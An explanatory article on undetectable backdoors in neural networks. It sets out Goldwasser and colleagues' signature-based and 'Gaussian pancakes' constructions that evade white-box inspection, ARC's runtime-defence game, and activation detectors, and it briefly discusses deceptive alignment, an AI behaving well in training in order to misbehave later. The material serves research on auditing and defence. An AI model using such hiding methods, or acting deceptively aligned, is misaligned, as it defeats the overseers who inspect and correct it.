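# Undetectable backdoors and obfuscated activations: how far access to a model's weights can reveal hidden defects

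## Inspecting a model from the inside, and the defects such inspection looks for

White-box inspection means examining a machine-learning model's internal numbers as well as its answers. Developers, auditors and security researchers use it to look for hidden defects, meaning bad behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. Its reliability is disputed. Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can detect certain defects, while other researchers have used quite simple tools to catch bad behaviour in language models with planted defects.

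The models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network takes an input written as numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The weights usually stay fixed after training. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. A large language model has billions of weights, none of them labeled with its function.

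### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies auditors by the access they have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and study the outputs. White-box access is access to the whole system. The auditor can train the model further and inspect its weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight or an input would change the output. Many grey-box arrangements fall between the two. In one, the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights, which for most purposes is as good as white-box access. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

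"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" appeared in January 2024, when the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had mostly been black-box. It argues that black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they miss failures that the usual test sets don't cover, including backdoors.

### The bank and its loan classifier

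The standard illustration of a backdoor comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A bank wants a program that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train one. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used in training. If the classifier gets 95% of 10,000 such applications right, the bank can estimate its true accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Snoogle would find it hard to cheat on this check.

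But Snoogle has trained the classifier so that a slight change to any application, perhaps only to the last few digits of the requested sum, flips the decision. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would refuse, telling them exactly how much to ask for. The bank's accuracy figure was correct but did not reveal this defect.

The planted change in the classifier is the backdoor. An application altered to activate it is a trigger, and the secret that lets Snoogle make these alterations is the backdoor key. Snoogle can use one key to make a trigger for every customer, and can share the key with friends. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), expresses the general idea with an original function f and a backdoored function f*. The two disagree on at most a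 small fraction ε of ordinary inputs, but they do disagree on the trigger x*. Held-out data can show that ε is small, but not where the disagreements lie or who knows how to find them.

### Why testing misses rare triggers

If a fault occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fault occurs on one input in a billion, the chance of hitting it in a million tests is about 0.1%. The tester needs about 690 million tests for an even chance and about three billion for a 95% chance. After a million tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three inputs in a million cause one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) likewise points out that once a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n almost always contains zero cases, and a probability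 of 10⁻¹⁰ looks just like one of 10⁻²⁰.

Such rare faults matter because people use models far more than they test them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion fault has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and is nearly certain to appear within a week.

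Their remedy is to measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, even if it doesn't on the first try, and extrapolate from the riskiest few queries to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That is a reasonable working assumption for accidents, but it fails for someone who holds a backdoor key, because that person can deliberately choose an input that triggers the backdoor.

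A planted trigger can be far rarer than one in a billion inputs. If only one particular pattern of 128 bits sets off the backdoor, a random input contains that pattern with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, which is too low for any feasible amount of random testing to find it.

Access to a model's internals can improve the odds of finding some rare faults. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance that a small language model produces one specified token (a word or piece of a word) when that chance is between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. The method takes the activations just before the output, keeps those that come nearest to producing the token, makes variations on them and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. A one-in-a-billion event can then be split into, say, nine successive steps with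 a chance of one in ten each, and a modest sample is enough to measure each step. The estimates carry some error because the method relies on an approximate description of normal activations, and the experiments covered only networks of up to four layers. A more important limit for finding backdoors is that the method needs near misses. A trigger that works like a password may not produce any, because a guess with one wrong character has no more effect than a guess with every character wrong.

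### A secret in full view

The classifier's weights determine what it will do with any application, doctored or not, so a bank that has the weights also has the backdoor. This does not mean that enough careful study will reveal it.

Cryptography works because this inference fails. For example, the published product of two three-hundred-digit primes completely determines both primes, and anyone given one of them can confirm it with a single division. But nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

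A problem is hard when no shortcut exists and the searcher has to do something close to trying every possibility. A huge number of possibilities isn't enough to make a problem hard. A hundred names can be ordered in more ways than there are atoms in the visible universe, but an ordinary computer can alphabetize them instantly because there is a shortcut. Without one, a machine that tried a billion billion candidates a second would take about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit secret.

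Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient, and treat it as feasible to run, if it takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible secret is infeasible by this standard because each bit added to the secret doubles the work.

Cryptographers assume that certain problems have no shortcuts. Nobody has proved this, but the problems have withstood long attack. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) state that their backdoor relies on adversaries having limited computation, since an adversary with unlimited time could discover its secret by exhaustive search. They are fairly confident in this limit because the assumptions behind it went through years of scrutiny when governments and researchers chose encryption standards meant to survive quantum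 computers.

The bank only needs to know whether a key exists, which may be easier than finding it. To make this question precise, we have to treat a trained model as a random draw. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same procedure on the same data gives a somewhat different model each time. Honest training therefore produces one distribution of possible models, and training with a backdoor produces another. The bank has a single model and wants to know which distribution it came from.

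Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at this task. Let A be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, receives one sample and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap

|Pr[A answers 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[A answers 1 on a sample from Q]|.

A detector that guesses by coin toss has an advantage of zero. One that gets 51 cases in 100 right, when both kinds are equally common, has an advantage of 0.02. Indistinguishability requires every efficient A to have a negligible advantage, which means that as the problem size n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

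Two distributions can differ in a way that matters and still pass this test. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* contrasts a loaded die, which enough throws will expose, with certain clouds of random points in many-dimensional space. These clouds look like a featureless ball from every direction except one, which reveals stripes. Someone who knows that direction sees the stripes immediately, but everyone else has too many directions to try. Cryptographers call a backdoor white-box undetectable when honest and backdoored models are indistinguishable in this way, even to an inspector who has all the weights.

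### Judging a model, or judging one input

So far the bank has been trying to judge the classifier as a whole before any customer applies, which is called static inspection. In runtime inspection, the bank instead waits for an application and checks whether the classifier is misbehaving on it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* stresses that showing static inspection to be impossible does not settle whether runtime inspection is possible.

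A static inspector would have to find the trigger from the weights alone, while a runtime inspector is given the input that contains it, because Snoogle's customer must submit the doctored application to get the loan. Christiano and colleagues give their defender both the full description of the model and the suspect input, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that static detection can be infeasible. But runtime inspection has to check every input and flag a suspect one before the decision takes effect. Activation monitors, which read a model's activations as it works and flag unwanted behaviour, are a form of runtime inspection.

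### Accident and design

Hidden defects also arise without anyone planting them. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, gives a geometric reason to expect them. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, where each input is a string of n independent random bits. Then almost every input is within roughly √n bit-flips of one the classifier gets wrong. For a million bits, that is on the order of a thousand flips, or 0.1% of the input. Anyone who finds one of these weak spots can exploit it. A planted backdoor can work on every input with far smaller changes, and in some designs only someone with the key can use it.

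For an inspector, though, the size of the change matters less than whether somebody was trying to hide it. An accidental defect takes whatever form training gives it, but someone who plants a defect and knows the inspection can choose a form that the inspection misses. Some cases fall in between, such as a saboteur who doesn't think about inspectors. Deceptive alignment is harder to place. It is the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to get the chance to behave otherwise later. Ordinary training would produce such a system without an outside adversary, yet the system itself might have reason to stay hidden. ARC models the training process as the attacker in this case, and grants that the analogy is imperfect.

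Researchers hold three views of white-box inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues, and more recently Bogdanov and colleagues, have shown that a planted defect can escape inspection even when the inspector has every weight. ARC's researchers respond that a defender need not find the defect in the weights, since it may be enough to catch the trigger when it arrives or to alter the model so that the trigger no longer works. The third view is that inspection finds the hidden defects that occur in practice. Its best-known support comes from Anthropic, which in 2024 used simple detectors on activations to catch models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. That work left open whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

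## The case that a planted defect can escape any inspection of the weights

Before 2022, researchers who called a backdoor undetectable usually meant that the detectors of the time had missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, who altered networks by hand and asserted that the changes left no artifacts. Their evidence was that the backdoors beat existing defences, but a new defence could always overturn that evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold against every detector anyone could feasibly run, including ones not yet invented. They conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can detect backdoors in classifiers, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of one.

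Two theorems support this conclusion, but both are narrower than it is. The signature theorem covers every classifier, but it shows only that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who tests the model from outside. The random-features theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who has all the weights, but only in a small and specialised kind of network.

### What the definitions require

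The definitions start from an honest procedure, Train, which takes labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h. The classifier answers +1 or −1, say for approving or refusing a loan. A backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor(D) returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk.
- Activate(x; bk) returns an input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

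In the loan example, the bank orders Train, but Snoogle runs Backdoor instead. It gives the bank the model h̃ and keeps the key bk. When a customer pays for profile-cleaning, Snoogle runs Activate on the application. The bound γ limits how far the altered application can be from the original, measured by either the number of changed entries or Euclidean distance. For models that return a score between −1 and 1, the definition lets the keyholder choose whether to push the score towards −1 or 1.

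This pair does not by itself make the backdoor hard to notice, so Goldwasser and colleagues add a requirement. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train, the agreed procedure, if the models produced by Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution. The inspector therefore has to judge only whether a model looks like a product of Train, not whether it is safe. If Train already produces fragile models, a backdoored one can pass as an ordinary fragile model.

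Black-box and white-box undetectability differ only in the access that the detector has, either to as many of the model's answers as polynomial time allows or to the complete model. (In much of the security literature the same words describe the attacker's access; here they always describe the inspector's.)

Even under the black-box version, a backdoored model can't be noticeably less accurate than an honest one, because measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test that would tell them apart. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. The white-box version also restricts how the backdoor can get into the model. In experiments, attackers usually insert backdoors through data poisoning, which means corrupting some of the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expect most backdoors made this way to fail their definition, because poisoning tends to leave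 statistical traces that existing tests detect.

Backdoors that meet this definition would also make it hard to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input flips its answer. Suppose a future training method produces only robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for it. An efficient certifier that approves 99% of the honest models must also approve almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones, even though every input to a backdoored model has a nearby trigger. Otherwise, the certifier could be used to detect the backdoor.

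Snoogle may also want to protect its business from imitators, since its customers see triggers. The third definition, non-replicability, compares two outsiders who both have the full model h̃, only one of whom can also request triggers for inputs of her choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing those triggers raises the chance of producing a new pair of close inputs with opposite answers by at most a negligible amount. Handing back a trigger she received doesn't count. A flat ban on finding such pairs might be impossible to satisfy, because the classifier may have natural weak spots that anyone can find.

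### A backdoor that only a signature can open

The signature theorem uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

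The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. The backdoor key is the key used to sign messages. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original classifier h.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the models h and h̃ disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is about as weak an assumption as cryptography has. The construction works for every training procedure and doesn't require the training data. With n-bit signatures, a trigger differs from the original input in at most n + 1 places. The input must be long enough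 to hold a signature, which is easy for an image but difficult for a short loan form.

The argument for non-replicability starts with an outsider who hopes to learn something from Snoogle's triggers. He could instead create his own pair of keys, replace Snoogle's verification key in the model with his own, and make as many triggers as he likes. These would look just like Snoogle's, so he could use them to find any weak spot that Snoogle's triggers would help him find. Snoogle's triggers could therefore give him an advantage only by helping him forge a signature.

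Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out in their lecture notes that an inspector who has the weights can examine the embedded verification circuit directly. Ordinary training doesn't put a signature checker next to a loan classifier, so its presence reveals the tampering. The inspector still can't find any input on which h and h̃ differ, because the verification key in the weights doesn't reveal the signing key. But finding the checker is enough for the bank to refuse the model, which is the purpose of detection.

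Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the checker in their main construction. They showed that a network only four layers deep can check certain lattice-based signatures, so the added checker could look fairly natural, but they could not prove that it would fool an inspector. They also considered indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic rewriting that makes two programs of equal size and identical behaviour impossible to tell apart. They judged its guarantee too weak, because an obfuscated program may hide what it does and still look like an obfuscated program. They made the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose deceptive models looked like nothing that natural training produces. Later constructions do use obfuscation, under their own conditions.

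### A secret direction in the random features

The random-features backdoor adds no circuit at all. It applies to a learning method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007, random Fourier features, whose classifier has the form

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit i has a list of d weights, gᵢ, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and a random offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. The product gᵢ·x multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The cosine turns the total into a number between −1 and 1, called a feature. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The decision is the sign (sgn) of the weighted sum of the features.

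This network has a single hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and never change. Most neural networks also start from random weights but then adjust all of them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could persist through further training.

The mechanism depends on the cosine repeating. Each feature is cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), so adding 1 to gᵢ·x + bᵢ is a full turn, which leaves the feature unchanged, and adding ½ is a half-turn, which reverses its sign. If gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 3.1, the three full turns drop out and the feature is the cosine of a tenth of a turn, about 0.81. At 3.6 and 4.6 it is about −0.81, because adding any odd number of half-turns reverses the sign.

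Now suppose that for some vector bk, gᵢ·bk is an odd number of half-turns (such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5 turns) for every hidden unit. Since gᵢ·(x + bk) equals gᵢ·x + gᵢ·bk, adding bk to the input reverses the sign of every feature. In a tiny network with features 0.81 and −0.31 and output weights 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is about 0.24, so the network approves the loan. Adding bk changes the sum to −0.24, and the network rejects it. The sum changes sign for any output weights, so the backdoor works whatever the training data were and however the trainer chose those weights, including by methods designed to make the classifier robust.

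Honestly drawn weights normally have no such vector. To make the backdoored version, an attacker chooses the key first, then draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·bk always lands very close to an odd number of half-turns. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes. As points in d-dimensional space, honest gᵢ form a round cloud, while backdoored ones form the striped cloud mentioned in the previous section, with thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of the key.

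Because the layers have some thickness, each feature reverses with a tiny error. If the weighted sum for some input were almost exactly zero, these errors could prevent the flip, so the theorem makes the mild assumption that the sum always stays at least a small distance from zero. If this holds only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that an attacker could flip the others with standard methods for finding adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier err even without a backdoor.

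Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variation in which gᵢ·bk is close to a whole number. Adding the key then leaves every feature unchanged, so a keyholder can change an application greatly and still get the same decision. They call the original and changed applications a semantic collision. In the sign-flip version, by contrast, a keyholder can change the decision with a small edit.

In both versions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, leaving the training examples, the algorithm and the fitting of the output weights unchanged. A bank could demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Cryptographers have reason to take this seriously, because Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards body NIST had approved for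 cryptographic use, turned out to contain a backdoor.

The key is hard to find in the weights, but using the backdoor can reveal it, because Activate adds the key, bk, to the input. A customer who has both the original application and the doctored one can subtract the first from the second to get the key, and can then doctor anyone's application. The bank could do the same subtraction, multiply the result by each row of hidden weights and find an odd number of half-turns every time, which would expose the tampering beyond reasonable doubt. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, even a large collection of leaked triggers would not help anyone make a new one.

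### Why a detector would break lattice problems

Goldwasser and colleagues show that any working detector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. They take this approach because a proof that no detector exists cannot go through every possible detector one by one.

Suppose an efficient algorithm A can distinguish backdoored random-features models from honest ones with more than a negligible advantage. We are given a batch of points and must decide whether they came from the round cloud or from pancakes. We use the points as the hidden weights of a network, draw the offsets, and train the output weights in the normal way. The result is exactly an honest model if the points came from the round cloud, and exactly a backdoored one if they came from pancakes. Running A on the model therefore lets us distinguish the two sources with the same advantage.

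So if A can detect backdoored models, it can also be used to detect pancakes. This holds whether A uses the weights, the model's behaviour, the training data or all three. Everything in the model apart from the hidden weights comes from a procedure that anyone can run, so it cannot contain any clue that was not already in the points.

The next link is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a point from the round cloud and z is a number between 0 and 1. In one case z is pure noise. In the other,

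z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, γ is now a scale factor (no longer the bound on the size of a trigger), and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to say which case it is. To see the connection with pancakes, keep only the pairs in which z is close to ½. If z was noise, the remaining points y still form a round cloud. If z followed the formula, γ(y·s) is close to a whole number plus a half for every point that remains, which is the pancake pattern. Anyone who can detect pancakes can therefore solve CLWE.

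CLWE is based on an older problem, Learning With Errors (LWE), in which the task is to solve a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The school method of eliminating one unknown after another would solve the system quickly if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that can handle them. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on this problem being hard to solve.

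Both problems rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some starting vectors. These vectors may be long and almost parallel even when the grid has non-zero points close to the origin. One standard problem is to estimate, to within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest non-zero vector in the grid. Another is to find a full set of nearly shortest independent vectors. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for such approximation problems on every lattice.

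A detector that succeeded on randomly generated models even slightly more often than chance would lead to a method for solving the underlying problem on all lattices, including the hardest. This makes the result strong, because many problems are hard in their worst cases but easy on typical ones. A backdoor built on such a problem would be secure only if Snoogle happened to pick a hard case.

The 2020 proof uses a quantum algorithm, so the backdoor's security depended on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers too. Gupte and colleagues gave a proof without the quantum step in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022), but it shows only that a problem in n dimensions is at least as hard as lattice problems in about √n dimensions. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists public-key encryption schemes among the applications of pancakes, along with the 2022 backdoors.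 A practical method for detecting pancakes would therefore matter for encryption as well as for loan classifiers.

Like the encryption built on lattices, the theorem rests on an unproven assumption and holds only against inspectors with limited computation.

### What statistical tests see

Spectral methods are among the best-known defences against poisoned data, but they fail here. They look for a direction in which a set of points is unusually spread out. Poisoned examples tend to share some feature that pushes a network's activations in the same direction, which increases the spread along it.

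In 400 dimensions, the theorem's parameters put neighbouring layers, or "pancakes", at most a fortieth of a standard deviation apart, and together the layers follow the usual bell curve. The variance along the secret direction is therefore almost exactly the same as along any other, and skewness and similar simple averages hardly differ either. The distribution looks unusual only when viewed along the secret direction, at a resolution fine enough to show the gaps between layers.

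A searcher also cannot find that direction by gradually getting closer to it. In the same 400-dimensional example, a view one degree off blurs the layers together and leaves a ripple of roughly 0.01% in the bell curve. Further off, the ripple shrinks to practically nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues point to independent evidence for this. Before anyone had linked pancakes to lattices, researchers had shown that algorithms relying only on averages over the data need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. Such results cover whole families of algorithms, but a cleverer algorithm might fall outside them. The reduction to lattices covers every efficient algorithm, assuming the lattice problems are hard.

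### How small a trigger can be

Goldwasser and colleagues also compare their triggers with naturally occurring adversarial examples. Changing about √d of an input's d entries is enough to move almost any input across a classifier's boundary, by the geometric argument in the previous section. The random-features backdoor needs only about d^ε changes, where ε can be any small positive exponent, and it works on every input that meets the margin condition. With d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, the backdoor needs about 10 changed entries, compared with about 100 for a natural adversarial example.

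The construction makes the secret direction involve only a few randomly chosen entries of the input and leaves the hidden weights for all other entries as they would be without a backdoor. This weakens the guarantee at practical sizes, which the asymptotic statement doesn't show, because the proof relies only on the hardness of the pancake problem in those few entries. Ten dimensions are far too few, since a computer solves lattice problems of that size immediately. Lattice encryption in current standards uses dimensions of about 500 and up, and with ε = ¼, 500 secret entries would require an input of 500⁴ entries, about 62 billion. Not knowing which entries to look at makes the inspector's task harder than this calculation suggests, but the proof doesn't account for that. The figures of 10 and 100 illustrate how the two quantities grow and are not a safe setting to use.

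Goldwasser and colleagues construct a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Their result assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

### What the key is worth

The definition of an undetectable backdoor does not require the key to be useful to its holder. Activate must flip the decision with a small change to the input, but people without the key may be able to do that too. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 paper never examined this possibility.

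They propose measuring the keyholder's advantage as the backdoor's strength. Their own work concerns collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output. Let δ₀ be the distance between outputs that the keyholder can always achieve, and δ₁ a distance too small for anyone without the key to reach efficiently. The strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the key gives its holder an advantage only if this ratio is greater than 1. They report that the pancake-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1, so people without the key can efficiently do better than its holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

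The formula for the classifier suggests one reason. For two inputs a distance r apart, the product of a feature's two values, averaged over the random weights and offsets, is ½·exp(−2π²r²). At r = 1 this is already about one in a billion, so the features at the two inputs are practically unrelated. An outsider without the key who tries a handful of steps of length 1, in almost any direction, can therefore expect one to flip the decision. These steps are shorter than the key, which is always at least 2 units long and is about 6.3 units long in the example with 10 changed entries.

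This also makes the comparison with natural adversarial examples somewhat less impressive. The √d figure is general, but particular classifiers can fail after much smaller changes, and cosine networks with weights of this size seem to be among them.

If a few random steps can flip a decision in an honestly trained model, the bank shouldn't use the model whether or not Snoogle has tampered with it, and anyone willing to experiment could do what the profile-cleaning service does. The 2022 random-features theorem therefore doesn't establish that a trainer can keep a hidden ability that others lack. The signature backdoor does give its holder such an ability, since nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, but an inspector with the weights can detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could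 have a backdoor that was both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The indistinguishability theorem is unaffected, because its proof doesn't depend on how hard the decisions are to flip. If the lattice assumption holds, an inspector who has every weight, the training data and any efficient test still cannot tell whether somebody drew the hidden layer honestly or planted a secret direction in it. If a direction was planted, anyone with the key could confirm it with one multiplication. For this kind of network, a thorough inspection that finds nothing is therefore no evidence that nobody tampered with the random draw.

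## The case that defence need not find the defect in the weights

If Snoogle can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection detects, the bank can't rule one out by studying the classifier's weights. But the bank mainly wants sound loan decisions, and it may be able to get them without learning whether the classifier has a backdoor. It could check each application as it arrives and refuse to rely on the classifier when an application looks suspicious, or it could use the classifier in a way that stops triggers from working. Researchers have proved that both approaches can succeed in some settings and fail in others.

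### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues describe runtime inspection as a game played over a class F of functions, such as all loan classifiers with a certain architecture. Each function takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger x*.
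3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She wins if she accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one. If the attacker failed to find a valid f*, she also wins when the coin picks the backdoored pair.

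The defender has the full description of the function she receives and can run it on random inputs from D. She never sees the other function and has no correctly labelled data. Guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The order of the first three moves makes a defence possible. A backdoor is a departure from some original function, and if the attacker could choose f, f* and x* together, he could swap the labels "original" and "backdoored". Defence fails even if he only sees a random trigger before choosing f. Suppose the class consists of four-digit combination locks, each of which opens on exactly one combination, and the random trigger is 4071. The attacker chooses the lock that opens on 4071 as his original, and a lock that opens on some other random combination as his backdoored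 version. The two disagree on only two combinations in 10,000. In either case the defender receives a lock and a random combination that almost certainly doesn't open it, so she can't do better than a coin toss.

Suppose the attacker has to commit to f before the combination is drawn, and he picks a lock that opens on 0213. If the draw then produces 4071, the only lock in the class that responds differently from his to 4071 is the one that opens on it. The defender can reject whenever the combination she receives opens the lock, and she wins 99.99% of the time.

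The rule also limits which backdoors the game describes. Snoogle computes its doctored applications from a key, and they are extremely rare among ordinary applications, so they don't behave like random draws from D. The game better describes a fraud in which Snoogle learns of one customer before it delivers the model and arranges for that customer's ordinary application to succeed.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

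With unlimited computation, how well the defender can do depends almost entirely on ε and on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that approve every loan below some limit have VC dimension 1, because for any single amount, one rule approves it and another refuses it, but no rule approves the larger of two amounts and refuses the smaller. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2.

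Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can reach is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) ),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and otherwise she does not.

The defender relearns the function. She wants to know f(x′), the original function's answer on the input x′ she has been given, because the suspect function's answer differs from it only when x′ is the trigger. She doesn't have f, but the suspect function agrees with f almost everywhere. So she labels random inputs with the suspect function and uses these examples to predict f(x′). A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 does this from m − 1 examples with an average error rate of at most VC(F)/m.

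The examples mislead the defender if they include an input on which f and f* disagree. She keeps m to about 1/(5ε), so that the chance of a set containing such an input is at most one in five. She repeats the prediction many times with fresh examples, so that the bad sets are outvoted, and rejects if more than half of the predictions contradict the function's output on x′.

If a class has a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor changes one answer in a billion, each prediction uses about 200 million examples and errs at most 0.5% of the time on average. The proof then implies that the defender rejects at most 1% of clean pairs and accepts at most 2% of backdoored ones. The two cases are equally likely, so she wins at least about 98.5% of games. In general, she wins with probability at least about 1 − 15 · ε · VC(F), less a small allowance for bad luck in the voting. Keeping that allowance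 below 0.1% takes about 1,400 votes, or some 280 billion runs of the classifier to check one loan application.

This proof also relies on the trigger being random, because the prediction's error rate is an average over inputs drawn from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of the few inputs on which the prediction fails.

No cleverer method can do much better. If the class can produce every pattern of answers on a set of inputs, the attacker can change the answer on one of them. The other answers don't reveal the change, because the altered pattern is as legitimate as the original. If D gives each of these inputs a probability of ε, except one that takes up the remaining probability, the attacker hides the change whenever the trigger falls on one of the inputs with probability ε. In the example, this limits every defender to about 99.95%.

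Rare triggers defeat ordinary testing but make this defence easier, because the defender can collect more clean examples when disagreements are rarer. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least of the order of its number of weights, so for a network with 100 billion weights the bound gives no guarantee unless ε is below roughly one in a trillion. A trigger that requires one exact 128-bit pattern is far rarer than that.

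Christiano and colleagues explain the defence as a kind of regularisation, a general name for methods that favour ordinary functions over contrived ones. When ε is small compared with 1/VC(F), the attacker has to choose a strange function, and the defender compares it with a more normal one that is close to it. Relearning is only one way of finding such a neighbour. In an appendix they have the defender draw a function h at random, with probability proportional to

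P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where f′ is the function she received, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and P is a distribution over the class that she chose in advance. She accepts if h and f′ agree on the input in question. Replacing f by f* changes each of these distances by at most ε, so it changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m at 100 million and ε at one in a billion, the factor is about 1.22. The attacker's edit therefore has little influence on which functions she consults. For a suitable P, this method matches the relearning defence except for a logarithmic factor.

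### Where limited computation defeats the defender

Both methods can take exponential time, so they show only that the information needed for a defence exists. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method reaches any desired confidence once ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in it, drawn from any distribution, and with high probability return a function that makes few errors. The defender can use this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. This may not help the bank much in practice, because it hired Snoogle to avoid training a classifier, and this defence requires it to train many.

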